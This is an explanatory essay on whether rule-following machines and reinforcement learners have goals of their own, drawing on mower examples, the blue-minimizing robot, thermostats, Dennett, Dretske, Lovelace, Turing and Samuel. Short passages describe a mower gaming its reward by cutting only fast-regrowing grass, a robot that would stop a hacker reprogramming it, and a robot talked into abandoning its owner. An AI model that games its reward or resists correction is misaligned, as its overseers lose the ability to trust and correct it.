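# Following a designer's routines or learning one's own goals: can the two kinds of machine be told apart in principle?

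## What is the difference between following routines and pursuing an objective?

An engineer can get a machine to do a job in two ways. She can write rules for what it does in each situation, as with a thermostat. Or she can give it sensors, motors and a measure of success, and let a learning algorithm discover by trial and error which behaviour scores well. The best-known method of trial and error is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical score after each one.

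Many people feel that the two machines differ in more than their construction. When an engineer writes out a machine's behaviour, the machine seems to have no goal of its own, only instructions that she derived from hers. A machine that has to discover what to do seems closer to having a goal itself. But an engineer also wrote the learning algorithm, and a computer executes it as literally as any other program. Whether the intuition is still justified is a question for the philosophy of mind as much as for engineering, and an example makes it much easier to think about.

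### Three mowers

Take three lawn-mowing machines. All three have the same owner, who wants short grass.

Mower A drives in parallel strips with its blade spinning. When something presses its bumper, it backs up, turns round, shifts over by the width of one strip and carries on. That is its entire program, and it has no sensor for grass.

Mower B does the same and also keeps a map. It works out its position from the turning of its wheels, and marks each square of lawn it has crossed and each square where it has hit something. A rule from its designer then sends it to the nearest unmarked square by a route that avoids the obstacles. B runs into the trunk of the apple tree the first time it reaches that corner of the lawn, but steers past it the second time.

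Mower C has wheels, a blade, a bumper, a camera and a sensor for the height of the grass. It has a list of movements it can make but no programmed mowing behaviour. On its first morning it may drive about with the blade off, spin on the spot or reverse into the hedge. After each movement, software computes how many centimetres the mower has just taken off the grass, and a learning algorithm uses that number to adjust what the mower does next time.

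A **routine** is a rule, set before the machine runs, that fixes what to do in a given situation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook of artificial intelligence, call this a condition–action rule and give the example of an automated taxi that starts braking if the car in front is braking. The passage appears in *The Fox and the Crow*, a set of lecture notes for a university course on philosophy and computing, which also gives the whole program of a robot vacuum cleaner in five lines. The robot checks where it is and whether the floor there is dirty. If the floor is dirty, it sucks; from location A it moves to B, and from B to A; then it starts again. Mower A is simpler, since the vacuum cleaner at least checks for dirt. Both are **fixed-routine systems**, meaning that the designer wrote all their responses and experience does not change them.

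A **policy** is the complete mapping from what a system has observed so far to what it does next. Mower A's policy depends only on whether the bumper has just been pressed and how far through its turn the mower is. Mower B's policy depends on much more of the past, because its map stores a history. B can therefore respond differently to the same corner on two visits, even though its policy is still exactly as the designer wrote it.

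The last three terms apply to mower C. An **objective** is the measure of success that a designer gives a learner without saying how to succeed. Mower C's objective is short grass over the whole lawn. A **reward** is the number that the learner receives after acting, computed from the objective. Mower C's reward is the centimetres of grass removed. Somebody had to choose that formula, and it is a **proxy**, something that the designer specifies in place of what she wants and that can differ from it. Researchers in the field often assume that a reward can express any goal, which is known as the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this assumption as one of the three dogmas. Short grass is easy to express as a reward, but an owner's wish for the garden to look cared for would be harder.

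A **learner** is a machine whose responses to the same situation change with experience in a way that tends to improve its score on some measure. C fits this definition. B arguably does too, since its responses change and it gets round the lawn with fewer collisions, though stricter definitions of learning would exclude it. Engineers would ordinarily say that C's policy changes whenever its learning algorithm makes an adjustment. But if all past rewards count as part of what C has observed, then C too has a single unchanging policy, defined by its learning algorithm.

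### One learning update

Each step of learning is small. Suppose C's memory is a table with a row for each situation and a column for each movement, and each cell holds an estimate of how much reward that movement will bring in that situation. The designer filled the cells with small random numbers. C usually makes the movement with the highest estimate for the current situation, but one time in ten it picks at random, because otherwise it might never try movements that started with a low estimate.

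C now has tall grass ahead. Its estimates are:

| Movement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Drive forward, blade on | 2.0 |
| Drive forward, blade off | 0.5 |
| Turn on the spot | 2.5 |

Going by the table, C would turn on the spot. This happens to be one of the random picks, though, and C drives forward with the blade on. It takes six centimetres off the grass, so the reward is 6. Then the battery runs flat, which is convenient, since nothing that happens afterwards needs counting. The algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward:

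new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.25, that gives 2.0 + 0.25 × (6 − 2.0) = 3.0.

One cell has changed, from 2.0 to 3.0, and is now higher than the 2.5 for turning. The next time C has tall grass ahead, it will cut it unless it makes another random pick, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. If the same thing kept happening, the estimate would rise to 3.75, then to about 4.3, and after ten such updates it would be about 5.8, approaching 6. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate would go straight to 6, but it would ignore everything that came before. A low rate averages over wet and dry days.

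So far the rule uses only immediate reward, but many of the moves in mowing earn none. Suppose C has reached the fence at the end of a strip. Turning round cuts no grass, so the reward is 0, and the rule above would drive the estimate for turning towards 0. Q-learning, a common algorithm, deals with this by adding to the reward the best estimate for the next situation, reduced a little because it lies in the future. Say the estimate for turning at the fence is 0.4. C turns, gets 0, and now has tall grass ahead, where its best estimate is the 3.0 from the earlier update. With a reduction factor of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, and the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.25 × (2.7 − 0.4) = 0.975. The estimate for turning has risen because turning leads to grass that C can cut. Over thousands of updates, value spreads backwards in this way from cutting to the manoeuvres that make it possible,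 and C may well end up driving neat parallel strips, much like A.

C starts with no mowing behaviour, but its designer supplied the sensors, the list of movements, the layout of the table, the rate of random picks, the learning rate, the reduction factor and the formula for the reward.

Roboticists have tried to go further than mower C. In *Bringing up robot*, Blank, Kumar and colleagues (2005) proposed a robot that would have no set task either, and whose behaviours would develop from its interactions with its surroundings. It would instead have a general motivation to keep itself in situations that are neither too easy nor too hard to predict. They would class mower C as conventional "task-oriented" design, because somebody decided in advance what it was for. Yet even their robot begins with built-in reflexes that let it wander and avoid obstacles. The full architecture did not exist yet,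 so their first experiments used set tasks with a teacher. In one, a small neural network learned to follow walls from sixteen sonar readings while a teacher supplied the right motor commands. No available machine is free of its designer's contribution, so the comparison between A and C has to be about which things the designer decided.

### The intuition about A and C

The owner wants short grass. A's designer reasoned that carrying a spinning blade over every part of a lawn would leave the grass short, and she wrote a program to do that. She did all the reasoning from the wish to the behaviour, and the mower got the result. In that sense A's behaviours stand in for the owner's wish. If A were put in a gravel car park, it would still drive in equally straight strips, because nothing in the machine has to do with grass.

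C received the wish (or a number that stands for it) without the reasoning, so it has to learn for itself which movements serve the objective. In the car park, every movement would bring a reward of zero, and C's estimates would gradually fall until driving in strips rated no higher than spinning.

*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar contrast in evolution. Evolution at first installed behaviours directly, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives, such as hunger, and left them to find ways of satisfying those drives in their surroundings. It gave the essay's author hunger, for example, but not the behaviour of opening the fridge for a slice of Swiss cheese, which the author worked out. The parallel with A and C is close, but it assumes that the reward number is C's own in a sense comparable to the way hunger is an animal's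 own. That assumption most needs argument, because nobody doubts that the hunger is the animal's own, but people disagree about whether the reward number is C's.

Mower B makes the contrast less clear. Its designer did nearly all of the reasoning and left the mower to fill in facts that she could not know, such as where the apple tree stands. There could be a series of mowers between B and C, each left to work out slightly more than the last, and it is not obvious where in the series a machine would stop carrying out the designer's solution and start finding its own.

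### Does it learn, does it have goals, and whose goals are they?

Arguments about machines like these often confuse three questions. The first is whether a machine learns, which depends on how its responses change over time. The second is whether it has goals, which depends on what explains those responses. The third, if it has goals, is whether those goals belong to the machine or to the people who made it. Answering one question doesn't always settle the others, as a couple of cases show.

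A program can have a goal, in the sense of storing one, without learning anything. The fox in *The Fox and the Crow*, an example the lecturer takes from the computer scientist Robert Kowalski, has the stored goal "I have the cheese" and a few beliefs, such as that the crow sings if the fox praises it. A search procedure works back from the goal through the beliefs to two actions the fox can take, praising the crow and picking up the cheese. If the program runs again with the same beliefs, it will produce the same plan. It is not a learner by any definition, but one can point to the line that states its goal, which nobody can do with mower A.

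The same notes also use "goal" in a much weaker sense: when the condition of a condition–action rule holds, the system has the goal of carrying out the action. In that sense, mower A acquires the goal of turning round every time it hits a fence, and any sizeable program has thousands of goals. People can't have this sense in mind when they deny that A has a goal. The lecturer asks of the five-line vacuum cleaner, "Does the vacuum have a goal? If so, what makes this true?", and the second question is the more important one here.

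The opposite case is learning without goals. Suppose that the owner fits mower A with a camera and a neural network that tells lawn from flower bed. The network learned to do this by supervised learning: people labelled thousands of photographs, and an algorithm adjusted the network until its answers matched the labels. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that such a network is not an agent, but that a system produced by reinforcement learning is. Both pass the test for agency that he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, since both have learned to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output brings about later. For example, mower C's turn at the fence earned no reward, but its estimated value rose because tall grass came next. During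 the network's training, its answer for one photograph had no effect on which photograph it was given next.

This is a plausible place to draw a line. But if Butlin is right, learning alone cannot set C apart from A, because the flower-bed network learns too. It also matters what C's learning responds to. Someone who thinks that C merely executes a program will answer that the designer put in its sensitivity to later consequences too, as the reduction factor of 0.9 in the worked example.

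*Machine Intentions*, an essay on the dispute between artificial-intelligence researchers and philosophers of mind, sets out an argument that would settle whether a machine's goals can be its own. Philosophers commonly distinguish original from derived intentionality: a thought is about something in its own right, while ink on a page is about something only because people use it that way. On this argument, the same distinction applies to action, so a machine built to a design has at most an agency derived from its designer's, even if it sometimes surprises her.

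A goal can be called **derived** if a thing has it only because someone made or uses the thing for that purpose, as a corkscrew is for drawing corks. A **goal of its own** would explain a system's behaviour without reference to what its designer wanted, though what that requires is disputed. Mower A's goal is easy to read as derived, as is that of the laser-firing machine in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay that assigns the goal to the people who had the robot built. C is harder to classify. Its owner wanted short grass and its designer supplied the reward formula, but neither had any view about turning at the fence, and an explanation of why C turns there has to refer to the numbers in its table.

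The question of ownership also matters in practice. In *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) ask how to ensure that what a robot learns on its own serves people's practical objectives and fits broader values such as safety. If mower A jams or flattens the tulips, the fault lies in routines that did not suit the garden. Mower C can also fail because of what it learns. C is rewarded for each centimetre of grass it removes, and the grass beside the compost heap grows back fastest, so C might learn to collect a high reward by spending most of its time there while the rest of the lawn grows long.

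## Whose goal does a machine with fixed behaviours serve?

If mower A's behaviours only stand in for a wish for short grass, the goal seems to belong to the people behind the mower and not to the mower itself. The argument for this has five steps:

1. The designer wants a certain result, in this case short grass.
2. She works out which behaviours will bring the result about in the places where she expects the machine to run.
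3. She builds a machine that carries out those behaviours, and it carries them out whether or not they bring the result about.
4. A system has a goal only if the goal makes a difference to what the system does. When its usual behaviour stops bringing the result about, the system must at least tend to do something else.
5. So the machine does not have the goal. The designer has it, and the machine's behaviours are a proxy for it.

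Suppose a stone knocks mower A's blade upwards, so that it spins ten centimetres above the grass. The mower will keep driving the same strips all summer without cutting anything. Its owner will notice within a fortnight and try to fix the blade. By the standard in step 4, the goal of short grass is hers and not the mower's, because only she does something different when the grass stays long.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps, which only describe how engineers work. Step 3 is true of mower A, but some machines with fixed routines, such as thermostats, do respond to their own results. Step 4 is the most difficult, because people who disagree about whether a machine has a goal often disagree about what having a goal requires.

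### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander made this argument in 2011 in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, using the robot of the title as his only example. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its entire program is to move forward a set distance, sweep the camera round, measure the colour of the image and, if the blue component passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the part of the scene that registered as blue before carrying on.

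Anyone watching would say that the robot's goal is to get rid of blue things. Perhaps a hospital uses it to destroy cancer cells stained with blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. To test this interpretation, Alexander sends the robot into a room where a grey projector is casting a hologram of a blue object. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. The robot ignores the projector because it is grey, and on every visit it shoots at the hologram, to no effect. Somebody then fits a colour-inverting lens over its camera, so that yellow objects register as blue. The robot does nothing to stop this person unless they are wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things.

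Alexander also supposes that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but can't read its code. Even if the module learned exactly how holograms work, the robot would still fire at them, because the program that controls the laser takes no input from the module. One commenter compared this to having one's motor cortex replaced by the robot's program. A person in that position would conclude that they had lost control of their limbs rather than that they had started to care about blue.

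According to Alexander, the robot is not minimising anything. He thinks that revising the description to say it minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except holograms, is like drawing an overcomplicated curve through a few data points. The goal belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and it became a "lost purpose" as soon as somebody turned it into code.

That last remark goes too far. The program with the fox and the crow is also code, and one can point to the line that contains its goal. If someone deleted its belief that picking up the cheese leads to having it, the program would no longer produce a plan that ended with picking up the cheese. The Department's purpose got lost because its programmers chose a particular kind of code, a condition–action rule that mentions blue and the laser but not the terrorists.

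Failing the hologram test also does not by itself show that a machine lacks a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, commented that the robot has no model of the world with which to predict the results of its choices. Another commenter, Wei Dai, then imagined a version with such a model. This robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and has a stored preference for fewer blue cells. It has a goal in a fairly strong sense, since it picks its actions for their predicted effects. Yet it would also fire at the hologram for ever, because its model predicts success every time. A hunter who shoots at a wooden decoy still wants a duck, and Wei Dai's robot makes a similar mistake but cannot be corrected. The better evidence that Alexander's original robot lacks a goal is its program, which contains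 nothing about results.

### Would it press the button?

In a sequel, Alexander proposes a test for telling a preference from a mere urge, and tries it on people. He imagines being on a diet and feeling an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If there were no cookie, only a red button that would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would happily press a green button that removed the urge to eat cookies, even though he would then eat fewer of them. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but would avoid a button that removed the wish, because without it he would never become an astronaut.

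Alexander counts only the boy's wish as a preference, because it stays the same when circumstances change and the boy will act to protect it. The blue-shooting robot has no such tendency. It would ignore a button that would delete its firing rule, unless the button was blue, and then it would shoot the button only because of its colour. In the comments on the first essay, Alexander contrasted this robot with one that had the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram that second robot to make cars, it would try to stop him, because otherwise more terrorists would survive.

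A system that passes this test very probably has a goal, but failing it is much weaker evidence that a system has none. To refuse the button, a system has to represent its own future wishes and foresee what it would do without them, and a dog digging for a bone can presumably do neither. A heroin addict might gladly press a button that removed the craving, yet may plan for days, raise money and find a new dealer when the old one disappears. That behaviour adapts to circumstances as well as the would-be astronaut's does. The button therefore tests whether someone endorses a goal, which is a stricter condition than having one.

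### What a thermostat controls

Richard Kennaway, replying to Alexander in the comments, objected to the whole approach. He argued that saying the robot has no goal because one can read its program is like saying it has no goal because it consists of atoms. In his view, explaining how a goal works doesn't show that there is no goal. He based his own account on control theory, the study of devices that hold some quantity steady. The quantity is called the **controlled variable**, and the value it should have is the reference value. The device acts to reduce the error, which is the difference between the two. Kennaway identifies the goal with keeping the error at zero. For the robot, he said, the controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and the action is firing the laser.

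The thermostat is a better example than the robot, and early writers on cybernetics, the science of control and feedback, were fond of it. According to DigiVis' *Reflections on Cybernetics*, the user desires a temperature, while the thermostat knows nothing about rooms or desirable temperatures and only removes the discrepancy between a set value and its thermometer reading. This resembles Alexander's view, since the goal belongs to the user and the thermostat is a mechanism, but an example from Kennaway complicates it.

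A candle placed next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the candle keeps the sensor 4 degrees warmer than the room, the thermostat switches the heating off whenever its sensor goes above 20, so the room settles at about 16. The thermostat keeps its own sensor at 20 degrees, but the user cares about the temperature of the room. The two are usually close enough that nobody notices the difference. The device can therefore have a goal different from the user's, and here the device's goal explains why the user is cold.

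The thermostat also passes step 4 of the designer-proxy argument, but only barely. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer, so its behaviour depends on whether the result has come about. But it has only one means of producing that result. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps calling for heat and cannot switch to another source.

Alexander accepted the thermostat as a control system but not the robot. He read the robot's program as a simple pairing of stimulus and response, in which the laser fires when blue appears. The program does not track how many blue objects there are. Kennaway answered that the robot is a control system because of its surroundings, where shooting at blue objects destroys them. He granted that Alexander had designed the example to be as close to stimulus and response as possible. The robot is at best a poor control system, because it fires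 and moves on regardless of what happened to the target, whereas a thermostat keeps acting until the reading is right.

Alexander's more general answer was that a goal must hold across contexts. If the robot's goal were to follow its program, it would use its laser on anyone who came to change the program. If its goal were to see less blue, it could fire once at its own camera and then stay still until someone turned it off. (A commenter pointed out that many people could meet their goals more easily through similar shortcuts, but don't.) Alexander also conceded that the robot does have goals in Kennaway's sense of the word, in which case he would instead claim that those goals are not reflective and do not carry over from one context to another. After that concession, the two disagree mainly about which phenomenon should be called a goal. Kennaway wanted to start with the kind the robot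 has, because he found the idea of a conscious, reflective goal too large and vague to be the starting point for a science of living things.

One commenter argued that "goal" applies to designer and robot in senses that are partly alike, just as "healthy" applies both to a person and to the food that helps to make them healthy. The designer and the robot work towards the same end, but only the designer intends it, and the robot is her means. That describes mower A well. It fits the thermostat with the candle less well, because the device and its user are no longer working towards the same end.

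Control theory can also explain why mower A seems so clearly to lack the goal of short grass. A has no sensor for grass, so nothing inside it holds the grass at any particular height. The owner does that by looking at the lawn and sending the mower out when the grass is long, so the feedback loop from the grass to the action runs through her. If A compares the speeds of its wheels to keep itself straight, then by Kennaway's standard it does have a small goal, to hold its course, although nobody wants a straight course for its own sake. The designer-proxy argument is therefore right about mower A and short grass, but it doesn't extend to every machine with fixed routines, because the thermostat's routine is as fixed as A's.

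### Original and derived purpose

The distinction between original and derived intentionality is a more general form of this dispute. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014), an online collection of short essays, credits the distinction to John Searle. On this view, the Chinese characters that Google Translate produces may be about horses, but only in the derived sense.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) uses a series of artefacts to build up the view that a machine's goals, like its meanings, derive from the people who made it, and then attacks that view. On this view, an encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their own use. If its contents were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might feel that there was someone at the other end, but the computer's goal of answering correctly would be as derived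 as the meaning of the printed pages. A chess program is less slavish, because its goal is to beat the person using it, but it is still a toy that someone built for amusement. Dennett observes that this train of thought has persuaded many people without really being an argument.

In 1981, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines cannot be agents, and Don Berkich discusses her argument in *Machine Intentions*. She held that an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires a first-person perspective that doesn't reduce to any other kind of knowledge. In her view, machines cannot have such a perspective, so any agency they appear to have comes from their makers.

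Baker took the second claim from an account on which intending to do something means thinking, with approval, "I shall do it". No description can replace the word "I" in that thought. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture, and no list of facts about the killer would force him to realise this. Baker argued that a computer has only facts of this kind and rules for transforming them.

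Berkich replies that this asks too much even of people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose the seconds he needed to escape the tiger. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if a favourable attitude to some result and a belief about how to get it cause the action in the right way. The
 words "in the right way" exclude accidents. For example, Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to go to London in England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker secretly diverts it to England. Smith's wish and belief put him on the plane, but he reaches England only by luck. Davidson's account does not require Smith to think about himself as "I". Baker later allowed a rudimentary first-person perspective to animals, such as a dog that wants its bone, remembers where it buried it, and digs there.

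A second complaint is that Baker pictured machines too narrowly. Berkich compares the machines she pictured to a wind-up toy car that came with notched plastic discs. Each disc, placed on a spindle, worked a lever that sent the car along a particular route, so whoever cut the notches had decided in advance where the car would go. Mower A is quite like this car, unlike the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told the rovers where to go, but they built their own maps and compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes before setting off. Berkich calls this intention-forming "of the crudest sort", and he admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes.

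The rovers resemble mower B, which has a map and a rule for choosing the next square. People chose the rovers' destination, but the rovers chose their routes based on the ground in front of them, so an explanation of why a rover turned left at a particular rock has to mention what its map contained. According to Baker's argument, this makes no difference to agency. If she is right, though, her argument does not help separate mower A from mower C, since neither has a first-person perspective and both would have only goals derived from their designers.

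Baker denies that machines act at all. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, allows them a minimal kind of agency and asks who set their goals. Her example is software that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk that the patient will harm themselves. It does this because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, so someone who studied only its workings could not explain the overestimate. Such a system might set goals for itself, but Popa regards these as sub-goals that serve the ones its designers chose. She thinks animals are different, since no research programme gave them their goals of survival and reproduction.

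Popa needs this account of goals to decide who is responsible when the software fails, and it seems right for that purpose. But as an account of what it is to have a goal, it relies heavily on the contrast with animals. If animals also got their goals from something else, then an outside source for its goals doesn't disqualify a machine from having them.

### The vending machine and the survival robot

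Dennett attacks this contrast. He starts with a soft-drink machine in the United States that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a state that Dennett calls Q, and we can say that Q means "a genuine quarter is here". If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts the machine into Q, the machine has made a mistake. But physically it did the same thing as it does with a quarter, so only the purposes of the people who make and use the machine justify calling this a mistake.

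Somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where standard vending machines cannot tell the quarter-balboa coins minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is now its function, although nothing inside it has changed, and an American quarter now counts as a worthless disc. Similarly, if mower A's owner sold it to a football club that wanted stripes on its pitch, the mower's job would become making stripes, though it would drive exactly as before.

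So far Searle and those who agree with him have no reason to object, because they think that artefacts have only derived purposes and that talk of a machine's mistakes is figurative. They do object when Dennett treats people in the same way, a step he introduces with a second machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until 2401 only by hibernating in a capsule. The capsule needs protection and energy for four hundred years. If you install it in a well-chosen spot, someone might decide to build a motorway there, so you put it inside a giant robot that can move.

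You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it should also be able to decide whether to cooperate or compete with their robots. It will work out subsidiary goals from its situation and its ultimate goal of keeping you alive, and some of these may occupy it for a century. Despite your best efforts, another robot might persuade it to give up its mission and serve some other cause at your expense.

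Anyone who says that artefacts have only derived purposes must say the same of this robot, and Dennett points out that we are in the robot's position. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. The bodies do the planning and moving that genes cannot do. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because it exists to preserve its owner, then ours are merely derived because we exist to preserve our genes. Dennett accepts this consequence but denies that it demotes us. He says our purposes are real and derive ultimately from natural selection, which has no mind and represents nothing.

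### Makers without purposes

One objection is that a corkscrew gets its purpose from people who want to open bottles, whereas natural selection and genes don't want anything. Dennett himself asks how a literal purpose could depend on a metaphorical one. He answers that selection is sensitive to reasons. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, so there is a correct answer to what hearts are for even though nobody designed them with that purpose in mind.

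Even if the objection is right and natural selection has no purposes, this does little to help Dennett's opponents. Humans do have purposes, so they came from a process that had none to pass on. Whatever makes our purposes ours must therefore lie in how we work or in what happened to us, rather than in something inherited from a purposeful source. There is no obvious reason why a robot could not have it too. The fact that the robot's maker had wishes of her own shows where the robot came from, but it would take a further argument to show that her wishes are the only ones involved.

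*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) distinguishes four claims that Dennett appears to want to make: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that the original kind does not exist. It argues that he fails to establish any of them for the contents of thoughts, which it takes to have meaning in their own right, unlike street signs. The four claims also fit together badly, because if there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it makes little sense to insist that humans have only the derived kind. The survival robot supports the more modest claim that being made for someone else's purpose does not prevent a thing from having purposes of its own.

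Yudkowsky's claim that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness helps to settle how much of the distinction is left. Fitness means, roughly, success in leaving descendants. People like sugar because ancestors who liked it tended to get enough energy, and people still like it in a supermarket, where it does them harm. If they were maximising fitness, they would have stopped liking it, and few of them would use contraception.

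Some animal adaptations are much like mower A's routine. Dennett describes a newly hatched cuckoo, which looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge. This removes competitors for its foster parents' attention, but the chick surely has no inkling of that. The benefit explains why cuckoos have the behaviour, just as the wish for short grass explains why A's designer programmed it to drive in strips. So the designer-proxy argument works on some animals too, and it gives the right answer about whether the chick has the goal of having fewer rivals.

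Yudkowsky's formula also counts against inferring that a machine has no goals because it lacks its maker's goal. People do not pursue the "goal" for which evolution shaped them, yet nobody infers that they have no goals. They want sugar, company and a good night's sleep, and most of them have never wanted to maximise the number of their descendants. Alexander's tests show that the blue-shooting robot does not have the Department's goal. To show that it has no goal at all, he also has to show that nothing else in it functions as one, which he can do only because its program is four lines long.

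On Dennett's reply, therefore, the distinction between original and derived purpose does not separate machines from organisms, but machines still differ greatly from one another. Nothing in mower A responds to the height of the grass. A thermostat responds to one temperature and has one way of changing it. A Mars rover has a destination and a choice of routes. The survival robot can form projects of its own and abandon them, and if another robot talks it out of protecting its owner, nobody will be able to explain its behaviour by what the owner wanted. These look like differences of degree, with no point in the series at which a derived purpose suddenly becomes an original one.

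Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was answering, thought that there was such a point. He wrote to Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when first built. In his view, until a machine has learned from its surroundings, its states have only the functions its engineers assigned, however well they anticipated those surroundings. The survival robot would then begin to have purposes within its first days or years of service, and mower A never would. Dennett replied that if trial and error within one lifetime can produce original intentionality, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to produce it too, so the cuckoo chick would have it without having learned anything.

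## Is a learning machine not also just executing what its designer wrote?

Dretske thought that learning could give a machine purposes of its own, but an engineer has to write the learning rule. When mower C raised its estimate for cutting tall grass from 2.0 to 3.0, it was carrying out arithmetic that its designer had written. If A's behaviour merely stands in for its designer's wishes because she wrote its program, the same seems true of C. The two mowers would then differ only in which program they run. People were arguing about this before anyone had built a computer.

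### From the Analytical Engine to checkers

*Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843) introduced English readers to a calculating machine that Babbage had designed but never finished. It was to run on punched cards and could in theory have carried out any calculation whose steps someone could write down. Luigi Menabrea wrote the description in French, and Ada Lovelace translated it and added long notes. In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

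Lovelace thought that people had to supply the method, but that the engine could then produce results they didn't already have. People often misread her remark as saying that nothing a computer produces can be news to its programmer. In the previous note, she pointed out that the engine can work out a formula that nobody has worked out before, as long as someone knows which operations to go through. Her example was eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations, which takes 330 repetitions of the same three operations (two multiplications and a subtraction). Three cards would be enough to order them all. She even suggested making up laws for series of numbers and running them through the engine to get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she doubted that this would be much use.

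Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of universal computing machines, replied to Lovelace a century later. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark was fair about the machines she knew but didn't rule out a machine that learns. Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Part of the education would use reward and punishment signals, which would make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. He had taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

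Turing noticed that the idea of a learning machine looks paradoxical. The rules by which a machine operates should describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before, so it seems that learning can't change them. Turing agreed that these rules are "quite time-invariant", and said that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid for a while and are then replaced. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws under it. In mower C, the formula for updating the estimates is like the Constitution, and the 3.0 for driving forward is like an ordinary law. Turing therefore accepted the main premise of the case against learners, that something in them never changes and that the designer wrote it.

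By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a famous program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May, used checkers programs to attack the popular belief that a machine can only give out what somebody has put into it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained that the simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move on several factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, gives each factor a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games it won, and plays on with those.

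According to Wiener, such machines could clearly beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and so were no longer completely under their makers' control. He thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights they settled on. But he admitted that the list of factors was rigid, and that the machines were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy from start to finish, both of which were limits set by the programmers.

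Samuel replied in *Science* in September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions it seems to have, he said, are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel had lost to the program himself, so he had more reason than most people to be impressed by it. He still disagreed with Wiener some twenty years later, when he wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

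Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Dennett's survival robot suggests a third possibility, that people could be mechanical and still have real purposes. But this does not refute Samuel's claim about the program, which is stronger when stated without words like "will" and "intention".

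### Every learner is also a table

A computer's learning algorithm is normally **deterministic**, meaning that the same memory and observation always lead to the same action and new memory. This can be true even of Mower C, which makes random picks, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, which can count as part of the memory. If the randomness comes from outside the computer, each random number can count as another observation.

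Call the machine's starting memory m₀, and let o₁ be what it observes after its first action, including any reward. The designer writes two rules. Rule U updates the memory after each observation, and rule A picks an action from the current memory:

first action = A(m₀)

m₁ = U(m₀, o₁), second action = A(m₁)

m₂ = U(m₁, o₂), third action = A(m₂)

The first action depends only on m₀. The second depends on m₀ and o₁, and the third on m₀, o₁ and o₂. Since m₀, U and A are all fixed before the machine starts, the only thing that can vary is the sequence of observations. So there is a single function f, also fixed before the machine starts, that gives the next action after any history:

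next action = f(o₁, o₂, …, oₙ)

There is no need to list past actions in the history, because they follow from the observations before them.

A learning machine that maps each possible history to a next action can be written out as a table with one row per history. If an entire history can count as a situation, then every row is a routine, and the learner is a collection of routines.

A learner plays a machine with two levers, and each pull wins or loses. The learner keeps an estimate for each lever, starting at 0.2 for both. It pulls the lever with the higher estimate, or the left one if the estimates are equal. After a win, it moves the estimate for the lever it pulled halfway towards 1, and after a loss, halfway towards 0. This is the same kind of update as mower C's, with a learning rate of 0.5.

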